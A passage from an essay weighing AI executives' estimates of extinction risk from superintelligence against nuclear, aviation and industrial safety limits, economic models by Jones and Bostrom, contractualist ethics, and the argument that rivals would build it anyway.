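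Unlike aircraft accidents, chemical plant accidents can kill people who live nearby and never chose to be involved. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

Hubinger's estimate is the best one to compare with these limits because he specified both an outcome and a time period. The table converts everything to ten years.

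| Activity | Outcome | Target, limit or estimate | Chance over ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% | NRC |
| One reactor | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.01% | EPRI |
| One aircraft, flying without a break | Accident caused by its systems | 1 in 10 million an hour | 0.9% | International Federation of Airworthiness |
| One industrial site | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.2% | HSE |
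| AI development worldwide | Human extinction | Over 10% in a decade | Over 10% | Axios |

Hubinger's probability is more than a hundred times the goal for core damage and more than a thousand times the objective for a large release. An aircraft that barely met the systems target would have to fly continuously for about 120 years before its chance of such an accident reached 10 percent.

The difference in consequences is even larger. A 10 percent chance of extinction over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year, or 83 million expected deaths a year. A reactor at the large-release objective would match that only if its accident killed about 8 trillion people.

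The comparison favors the nuclear industry in one respect, because the targets apply to each reactor and the world has roughly 400. If every reactor barely met the core-damage goal, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 4 percent a year, which is higher than Hubinger's 1 percent. Society can tolerate that risk because a damaged core usually kills few people or none, and the rest of the world carries on. Extinction would kill everyone, so its risk has to be judged for the whole planet.

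A more serious objection is that the numbers are of different kinds. Aircraft targets draw on accident records and reactor estimates come from detailed models of how pumps, valves and operators fail, while Hubinger's 10 percent is a judgement. But regulators do not treat a weak estimate as permission to go ahead. Under an NRC guide, an operator who wants to change a licensed reactor must show that any added risk of core damage is small, and openly address the uncertainty in the calculation. The FAA also does not let manufacturers rely on probabilities alone. Designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. Häggström complains that AI companies have nothing equivalent to show.

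The nuclear limits may also be a bad model to copy. In *Should GPT exist?*, written while he was working with OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson blames anti-nuclear activists for making nuclear power so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel instead. If he is right, excessive caution about one danger made another worse. That is a reason to consider the harm strict limits can do, and it might justify a looser limit for AI than for reactors. But the limit would have to be at least a hundred times looser to allow the risk Hubinger estimates.

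### Compton's three in a million

According to a famous story, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, set a numerical limit on the risk that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with him about it in 1959, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account. Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, close to the 8,000 that troubled Häggström.

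The story may not be true. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, wrote in the 1970s that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe dates the scare to 1942 and says that his own calculations soon satisfied the colleagues who had raised it. He says Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying. Bethe also maintained that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter than three in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million, but also takes its figure from Buck's article. The evidence that anyone set a limit in advance is therefore one magazine article, written 14 years after the test.

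The idea is still in use despite the doubts. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner, urged AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release all-powerful systems. His own calculation put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent.

Any calculation of the kind Tegmark proposes would rest on assumptions that others could reject, because nobody knows a law that predicts how superintelligent machines would behave. The Manhattan Project's physicists, by contrast, could show that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than the nuclear reactions produced it, so the fire would go out. Tegmark's 90 percent deserves no more trust than Amodei's 25 percent merely because it was calculated. Still, if a company published its calculation,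 outsiders could see which assumption produced the answer and dispute it.

### Aaronson's 2 percent

Aaronson's Faust parameter is a limit of the same sort as Compton's, but nearly 7,000 times as high. Aaronson defined it narrowly, as the greatest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers, where they exist, to humanity's greatest questions, such as the true theory of quantum gravity and the nature of consciousness. He said his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

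Two percent of the world's population is 166 million people, so a 2 percent risk of extinction is very high even in exchange for the theory of everything, and a company that releases a somewhat better chatbot offers far less than that. Häggström restates the parameter as a limit on the risk from continued AI development, which is closer to the decision executives face, but Aaronson's original wording gives them much less justification for taking the risk. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the limit in either version.

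Aaronson has also given 2 percent as his p(doom), which is separate from the 2 percent risk he would accept. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he reached his p(doom) by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology". He took the geometric mean (the square root of the product, here about 2.2 percent) of 50 percent, which his friends who worry about AI might consider sane, and 0.1 percent, which his other friends might. Someone who would accept a 2 percent risk but expected a 20 percent risk would have to oppose going on.

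A limit of this kind also has to specify what it applies to. If Altman may take a 2 percent risk with every new model, his rivals can claim the same allowance for theirs, and the accumulation that Häggström warns about speeds up. If each of *n* releases carries an independent risk *p*, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A limit of 2 percent per release would allow a cumulative extinction risk of about 18 percent after ten releases and 51 percent after 35. Five companies with seven releases each would reach 51 percent without any of them exceeding the limit. To hold the total over 35 releases to 2 percent, each release would have to stay below about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700, and somebody would have to divide the allowance among competitors.

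The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which may not be true. If the danger comes from a flaw that every model shares, 35 releases might be hardly more dangerous than one, because if the first is safe, the rest probably are too. But later models will be more capable, so their individual risks could be higher. The 51 percent figure is therefore not a forecast, though it does show why a limit per product is the wrong kind of limit.

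### The Learned Hand test

American negligence law has a formula that compares the expected loss with the cost of preventing it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

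B < P × L.

Since most precautions only make an accident less likely, *P* is best understood as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could spend an extra year on safety before releasing a model. The delay would cost the company and its customers $100 billion, and the work would lower the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. If we value each of 8.3 billion lives at $1 million, far less than US government agencies do, the loss *L* is $8.3 quadrillion. Lowering the chance of that loss by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $8.3 trillion, or 83 times the cost of the delay, so a developer who skipped it would be negligent.

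If the stated probability is a hundred times too high, the developer no longer has to delay. The same year of work would lower the chance of extinction from 0.1 percent to 0.099 percent, so *P* × *L* would fall to $83 billion, less than the $100 billion cost of the delay. A cheaper precaution would still be obligatory, since $1 billion of extra testing that achieved the same reduction would be worth 83 times its price. Only expensive measures therefore depend on the stated probability being roughly right.

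*P* is hard to estimate because an executive's stated probability gives the starting level of risk, not how far a given precaution would lower it. That reduction could be zero if a rival released an equally dangerous model in the meantime. *B* is also uncertain because it should include whatever the public loses by waiting. Negligence law has a practical limit here too, since it works by making careless people pay their victims afterwards, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate.

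## Can the hoped-for benefits justify a risk imposed on everyone?

An executive can accept his own probability, admit that his company adds to the danger, and still argue that the gains justify it. Amodei could argue this. When he gave Axios his 25 percent, he paired it with a 75 percent chance of things going very well, and his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is his fullest account of what that would look like. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* describes the essay's central idea as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. Amodei hopes for cures for most diseases, much longer lives and rapid growth in poor countries.

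The strongest form of the reply is that people die every day of diseases that more advanced medicine could cure, and that these deaths would continue if the world gave up on advanced AI.

In a crude calculation, extinction scores 0, the present scores 1, and the good future scores *G*. A 75 percent chance of *G* beats the present if 0.75 × *G* is more than 1, so the good future only has to be more than a third better than today. That is hard to achieve if an extra century of progress mostly makes people richer, though it sounds easy for a world with an extra century of medicine.

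### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, society runs the AI for *T* years. Each year, consumption grows at a rate *g* and the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

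The answer depends on how much good extra consumption does people. Jones uses a standard utility function, in which death scores zero:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, wellbeing can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

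Society should keep the AI running until the value of a year of life rises to *g*/δ years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

Suppose AI brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Then *g*/δ is 10, and the value of a year of life has to rise from 6 to 10. With γ = 1, that value rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at that risk is 67 percent. The society in Jones's model would therefore accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer.

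With γ = 2, the value of a year of life rises much faster as people get richer. It reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher, and the total risk over that time is 4 percent. With γ = 3, the total risk is 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones says that his two yearly risks are "completely made up", so the example shows how sensitive the answer is and does not estimate the danger.

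His second model fits the executives' figures better, because the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The table lists the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
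|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth could make life at most a sixth better, because life today scores 6 and the maximum is 7. To justify a 25 percent risk of extinction, life would have to become a third better. Ordinary growth would deliver about half of the possible gain anyway, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 14 percent to 7.1 percent. Setting γ to 1 avoids this limit, but then any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1.

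Longer lives change the result because the ceiling does not limit the value of extra years. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the future scores 325 without AI and 458 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. Amodei's 25 percent would fall below that limit even if all of it were extinction. If AI only made people richer, 25 percent would be at least three times the highest acceptable risk for any γ of 2 or more, so a defense based on benefits has to rely on medicine.

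The cures Amodei hopes for count in favour of superintelligence only if people could not get them more safely, whether from narrower AI systems or from human researchers with more time.

Jones can trade longer lives directly against extinction because he treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person faces the same odds of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that a model that reflected this view could set lower limits on acceptable risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to treat the two cases differently. People who care about more than themselves can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, but having children doesn't insure them against extinction.

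Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise Jones's limits. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not reduce mortality, because more is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 to 91 percent. The second result depends a good deal on Jones's assumption that the birth rate is constant, which means a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In his simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

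### Surgery for the dying

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison between superintelligence and Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient may die during surgery but will die of the disease without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

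He counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations to later work. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, for as long as they live. That works out at a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, then increases life expectancy if

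(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is the risk above which average life expectancy falls, and it is a poor guide to what anyone should accept. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Then a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would still raise average life expectancy. He adds more realistic assumptions in later models, partly because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

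Those models also allow the developer to wait. Safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. In the simplest version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. At that point, another year of research would save about as many people from extinction as the year's delay would cost. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

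| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the launch threshold P* is about 19 percent, so a developer who starts at 20 percent should wait eight months and then launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's other assumptions change this result, but not by much. The wait becomes 2.6 years if people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before. It drops to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and returns to about a year if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the last.

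The assumed death rate has a larger effect. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years gives a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, or about 208 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the population. The constant rate overstates early deaths because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. Using 0.75 percent instead lowers P* from 19 to about 6 percent and lengthens the eight-month wait to 11 years, or somewhat less once we allow for people growing older. Bostrom's framework can therefore support a much longer delay than his table suggests.

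Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, this pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

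Häggström angrily accuses Bostrom of setting himself up to publish calculations that favour haste and then deny responsibility by saying that they merely follow from a person-affecting view. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. He also doubts that the model captures what people want, because he thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey to support his view either. Häggström's most alarming example, an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk, comes from the row of Bostrom's main table in which waiting brings no safety progress.

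Readers of the paper's web version raised similar objections. One complained that the surgery comparison left out the patient's preferences, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible ethics and was worth studying separately. Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. With Bostrom's numbers, a medieval king should have staked all his subjects' lives on any elixir with better than a 3 percent chance of working. This objection is serious because most of us are glad that nobody made that bet.

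### What a year's delay costs

The argument from benefits is mostly about whether to build superintelligence at all, but an executive usually has to decide whether to build it now or later. A safe system that could find a cure this year could also find it next year. Amodei's 75 percent is therefore a reason to build at some point, but the case for building now depends on what people would lose by waiting.

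Jones's models leave out the option of pausing to make AI safer, though he says it may be best to delay until no one can lower the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's work to include such pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of optimal pauses. With the code corrected, a pause was worthwhile in some cases where the table had shown none.

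Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people. If launching superintelligence a year later means that 62 million people die whom it would have saved, the delay must lower the chance of extinction by roughly 0.75 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.3 billion) for the expected lives saved to equal the lives lost. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent would need the delay to reduce it to 9.25 percent. Someone who puts it at 25 percent would need the delay to remove only a thirty-third of the risk.

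The figure of 62 million holds only if superintelligence would eventually prevent every death, including those from accidents and wars. If it could prevent only half of them, the break-even point would also halve. Introducing the new medicine slowly would not change the total much, because a one-year delay would still push the whole rollout back by a year.

The sum also counts all deaths equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill children as well. Counting the years of life lost would therefore favour waiting, unless everyone can expect to live another 1,400 years. Counting future generations would also strengthen the case for waiting. However, the sum leaves out the poverty and illness that people would endure for another year, and any war or pandemic that superintelligence might have prevented.

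Most importantly, it assumes that the extra year makes AI safer. If it does not, people have died for no benefit.

By the same arithmetic, if only people now alive count, even a pause that eliminated a 10 percent risk of extinction would do more harm than good if it lasted longer than about 13 years. For someone who believes the risk is 1 percent, the limit is 16 months. An executive who states a higher probability of extinction should therefore be willing to accept a longer delay.

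### A few people choosing for everyone

AI executives would be taking this bet on behalf of everyone else, and moral philosophers disagree about whether good odds are enough for that.

Under expected-value reasoning, the benefits can justify the risk if they outweigh it in total, regardless of who makes the choice. With risk aversion (γ) at 2 or 3, a 10 percent risk of extinction exceeds Jones's limits if AI brings only wealth, but falls within them if AI doubles lifespans. Even then, the executives should wait if another year would lower the risk by more than three quarters of a percentage point. An advantage of this approach is that it counts people who are dying now, whom a cautious public might forget.

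But adding up everyone's gains and losses hides how much the gains differ from person to person. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes ten times the average should accept no more than about 0.15 percent. Bostrom likewise finds that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. Rich executives should therefore be among the most cautious people, at least on their own behalf. Bostrom also mentions that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, which could outweigh their caution.

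Contractualists refuse to add up benefits across people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Objections have to come from individuals. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast, but Scanlon says we must rescue him however many millions are watching. If he is right, no number of customers with better chatbots can justify exposing one person to a serious risk of death. Cures are different, because a patient who will die without one has as strong an objection to delaying AI development as anyone has to rushing it.

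In that book, Scanlon used the probability of harm to decide how much care people must take, but he did not give a victim's objection less weight when the harm had been unlikely. He could therefore permit air travel, because airlines take great care and a ban would burden everyone. A 10 percent chance of killing everyone would demand far greater care. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that developers have not taken that care.

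Johann Frick, in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), looks instead at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A vaccine that greatly improves every child's odds is justifiable to every child, even if doctors know it will not protect a few of them. By this test, a 10 percent extinction risk could be permissible if Bostrom is right about the benefits, because a 90 percent chance of 1,400 years is better for a healthy 20-year-old than a guaranteed 60 years.

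The prospects look different when the alternative is to wait. The same 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay is in her interest if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 0.07 percentage points. An 80-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 5 percent, would need a reduction of several percentage points. A patient with weeks to live would rather not wait at all. If the decision must go to whoever has the strongest individual objection, the dying patient could require developers to hurry at almost any risk to everyone else.

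Contractualists can avoid this by holding that a claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to be rescued. A dying man may ask his doctor for an untested drug, for example, but he may not ask her to put it in the city's water supply. If they are right, the 20-year-old can reasonably reject a 10 percent risk when waiting would offer her the same benefits more safely. Her objection is weaker if waiting would not reduce the risk.

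Rights-based accounts focus on the person exposed to the risk. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues that imposing a risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options. Setting traps along some of the paths a walker might choose deprives him of safe routes, even if he never steps in a trap. Extinction risk is an extreme case because nobody can avoid it by choosing differently or moving elsewhere. On this view, developers who imposed a 10 percent risk of extinction without adequate justification would have wronged everyone, even if their systems turned out to be harmless.

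### The universal veto

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, though other considerations can override it. If everyone could insist on this right, a single objector could stop any road, power station or vaccination programme, and technological progress would end.

Häggström asks whether the medical rule of informed consent should apply to AI. Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban. He reports Hansson's view that anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical rule is a poor fit for projects that affect whole societies.

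Hansson proposes replacing the veto with a test. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes this test. Drivers endanger one another without asking for consent, but they all share in the benefits of the system, such as being able to get to work.

A 10 percent risk of extinction would have difficulty passing Hansson's test, though its size alone does not make it fail. A rice farmer in Bangladesh poses no comparable danger to Sam Altman, so the farmer's advantage would have to come from the cures and wealth AI might bring. An equitable system would need a way to get them to him, and a company's hope that they will spread does not yet provide one. The farmer could also object that the arrangement does not work to his advantage if a slower one would bring the same cures at less risk.

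Häggström wants the public to decide collectively. In his 2025 paper he called for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Majority approval would still expose a large minority to the risk against its will, and no existing institution could hold such a vote. Häggström might also dislike the result, since many voters are poor, old or ill, and Jones and Bostrom both give them reasons to take the gamble. But a vote would at least take the decision away from a few executives.

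Bostrom addresses the point briefly in his replies to readers, saying that the patient in his surgery example "presumably gets to make the final decision". That concession matters because the executives are closer to the surgeon than to the patient. A surgeon may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would die before he could be asked, but the public can be asked. Taking a year to do so would be justified, despite the lives lost to the delay, if safety research in that year cut the risk of extinction by three quarters of a percentage point.

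## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

Waiting a year helps the public only if it also delays the danger. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, everyone may face the same risk on the same date. The replaceability reply is that stopping would change nothing, because someone else would do the same work. Häggström finds this attitude in a 2019 remark by Altman that "technology happens because it is possible". Coxon attacked it when he resigned from Anthropic. Nolan quotes him asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

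This reply depends on the factual claim that if one company stopped, its rivals would build equally dangerous systems at about the same time, so the company's marginal risk, the danger its own work adds, is close to zero. It also depends on the moral claim that a company is responsible only for the difference its own choice makes. If both are true, the company is responsible for almost none of the expected deaths, and its chief executive can estimate a 25 percent chance of extinction and keep building without contradicting himself.

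### How complete the replacement must be

Suppose that the total risk is 20 percent, all of it extinction, and that each of five equally dangerous companies accounts for four percentage points. If one of them stops and its rivals make up a share *r* of the danger it would have added, its marginal risk in percentage points is

m = 4 × (1 − r).

| Share replaced by rivals | Marginal risk | Expected deaths |
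|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points | 332 million |
| 90% | 0.4 points | 33 million |
| 97.5% | 0.1 points | 8.3 million |
| 99.9% | 0.004 points | 332,000 |
| 99.9997% | 0.000012 points | About 1,000 |

A company that adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction still adds about 8 million expected deaths. The charge against it therefore fails only if others would create almost all of the same risk without it. The four points are an invented figure, and a minor developer's would be much lower, but the executives who say someone else would build it anyway mostly run the leading companies.

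An executive also can't be sure how fully rivals would replace his company. Suppose he is 90 percent confident that they would replace it entirely, and thinks they would otherwise replace none of it. His company's marginal risk is then 0.4 percentage points on average, or 33 million expected deaths.

A rival that would eventually build all the same systems may also build them later. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a leader that keeps going may bring dangerous systems forward by six months. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Six more months of research would lower a 20 percent risk to about 19 percent, so a company that brings the systems forward by six months adds one percentage point, or about 85 million expected deaths. Bringing them forward by one month adds about 15 million.

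However, an earlier launch could save people who would otherwise die while waiting. With 62 million deaths a year, a launch six months earlier could save at most 31 million people. On these figures, hurrying does more harm than good if research removes more than about 4 percent of the risk each year. An executive who says that a rival would build the same system within months is admitting that his own company may bring the danger forward by months.

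### Answering only for the difference one makes

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003) examines the moral claim that an act doesn't matter if someone else would do it anyway. Its main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that his country would do better not to pursue this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Most people would dismiss the killer's excuse, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

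Glover separates this excuse from a weaker one, that a person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling some guilt, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover's principle of divisibility is that if a hundred acts like mine together cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it.

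That defeats the excuse that one company's share of the risk is negligible, because a villager can eat any bean that a bandit leaves behind. But it doesn't defeat the chemist's excuse, since another chemist will take the job if the first turns it down.

Glover answers the chemist by pointing to the side effects of refusing the job. The chemist could do more useful research elsewhere. If he refuses on principle, his colleagues may think less of weapons work, which wouldn't happen if he applied and was merely turned down. He could also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover uses the term "spirals" for side effects that feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

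Side effects do not always settle whether someone should refuse the work. Glover allows that an obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job, while a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The chief executive of a frontier developer is much more like Russell, because investors, governments and rivals would all notice if he stopped. They might not follow him, but he cannot assume that he would influence nobody.

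Glover does not think people should refuse simply to keep their own hands clean. He discusses a line from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. He thinks a person who follows this principle when refusing would make the outcome worse is protecting his own virtue at other people's expense. The reply that someone else would build it anyway therefore holds up against Glover's criticism if someone else would fully replace the person who leaves, and if staying has no worse side effects than leaving.

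In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit corrects several mistakes in "moral mathematics", and one correction helps the executives. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. I could be one of the four, or I could save ten other people elsewhere by myself, and a fifth person would take my place. If each rescuer gets an equal share of the credit, I save 25 people by joining and only ten by leaving. But 110 people survive if I leave and only 100 if I join, so I should leave. Parfit concludes that we should not simply divide a group's results among its members. By the same reasoning, we cannot simply divide the deaths implied by a 20 percent risk among five companies.

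Parfit also gives a case that counts against the executives. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Kagan (2011) describes the same problem more generally, as one where the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, but no individual seems to make a difference. If five companies were all perfectly replaceable, each would have a marginal risk of zero, and judging them by marginal risk alone would hold none of them responsible for the 1.66 billion expected deaths that a 20 percent risk implies.

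Parfit's argument therefore defeats the claim that a company that adds no risk bears no responsibility. It is less clear what a single executive should do. Both gunmen could have held their fire, but an executive who stops alone may leave the public in the same danger. He still has a reason to try to change what the whole group does, and he cannot excuse himself from trying by saying that his own company makes no difference.

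Parfit also counts ignoring very small chances as a mistake. Suppose each of the many components in a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe. If there were many such reactors and engineers ignored chances of that size, there would soon be a disaster. A marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points is a thousand times larger than one in a million.

William MacAskill is more sympathetic to replaceability. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next applicant would save nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. He applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and give away much of her salary. The company would emit no more carbon dioxide than if it had hired someone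 else, and the people who received her donations would be better off. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, kept them deliberately inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

MacAskill's argument gives AI executives less help than it seems to. He asks which career does the most good, and says he isn't discussing what anyone is obliged to do. He does not defend "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. He also recognises that replacing one worker with another can change who gets hurt. He thinks the good must then clearly outweigh the harm, and he doubts it would be right to bomb a factory, knowing that 100 civilians would die, to save 101 others.

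Sophie also fills a job that exists whether or not she applies, while a company's founder creates new jobs. In Häggström's account, distrust of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then produced Anthropic and xAI. The number of companies trying to build superintelligence went from one to four, even though each new founder could say that others were already trying.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, later became more cautious. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns that anyone who wants to be confident that replaceability makes their impact small needs a much more detailed analysis. An executive can still defend himself, but he needs evidence that rivals would replace his company fully and promptly, that stopping would influence nobody, and that he is using his position to do some good.

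### Coal and oil in court

Fossil fuel companies have defended similar claims in court, where lawyers call the argument market substitution. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*, a mining company wanted to open a coal mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales. The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) found that mining and burning the coal would emit at least 37.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The company's expert argued that if Australian mines did not meet demand, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He added that emissions might then rise, because Australian mines operate to higher environmental standards.

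Brian Preston, the court's chief judge, refused permission for the mine. He found that the company had not proved that substitution would happen, partly because it had produced no evidence on the price and supply of other coal. He cited a 2017 American appeal ruling that had rejected "perfect substitution" as contrary to basic economics. If a mine closes, coal becomes scarcer and more expensive, so customers burn less of it. Preston also thought that developing countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. Finally, he found the argument illogical, because an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable just because a "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative might cause it too.

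Preston's reasoning has a weak point. To show that steelmakers did not need Rocky Hill, he relied on the experts' agreement that other Australian mines could meet the demand. But if those mines sold more coal because Rocky Hill was refused, the refusal would prevent much less than 37.8 million tonnes of emissions. His argument about the logical flaw doesn't depend on that figure, but someone who cares only about total emissions would reject the argument if substitution were certain.

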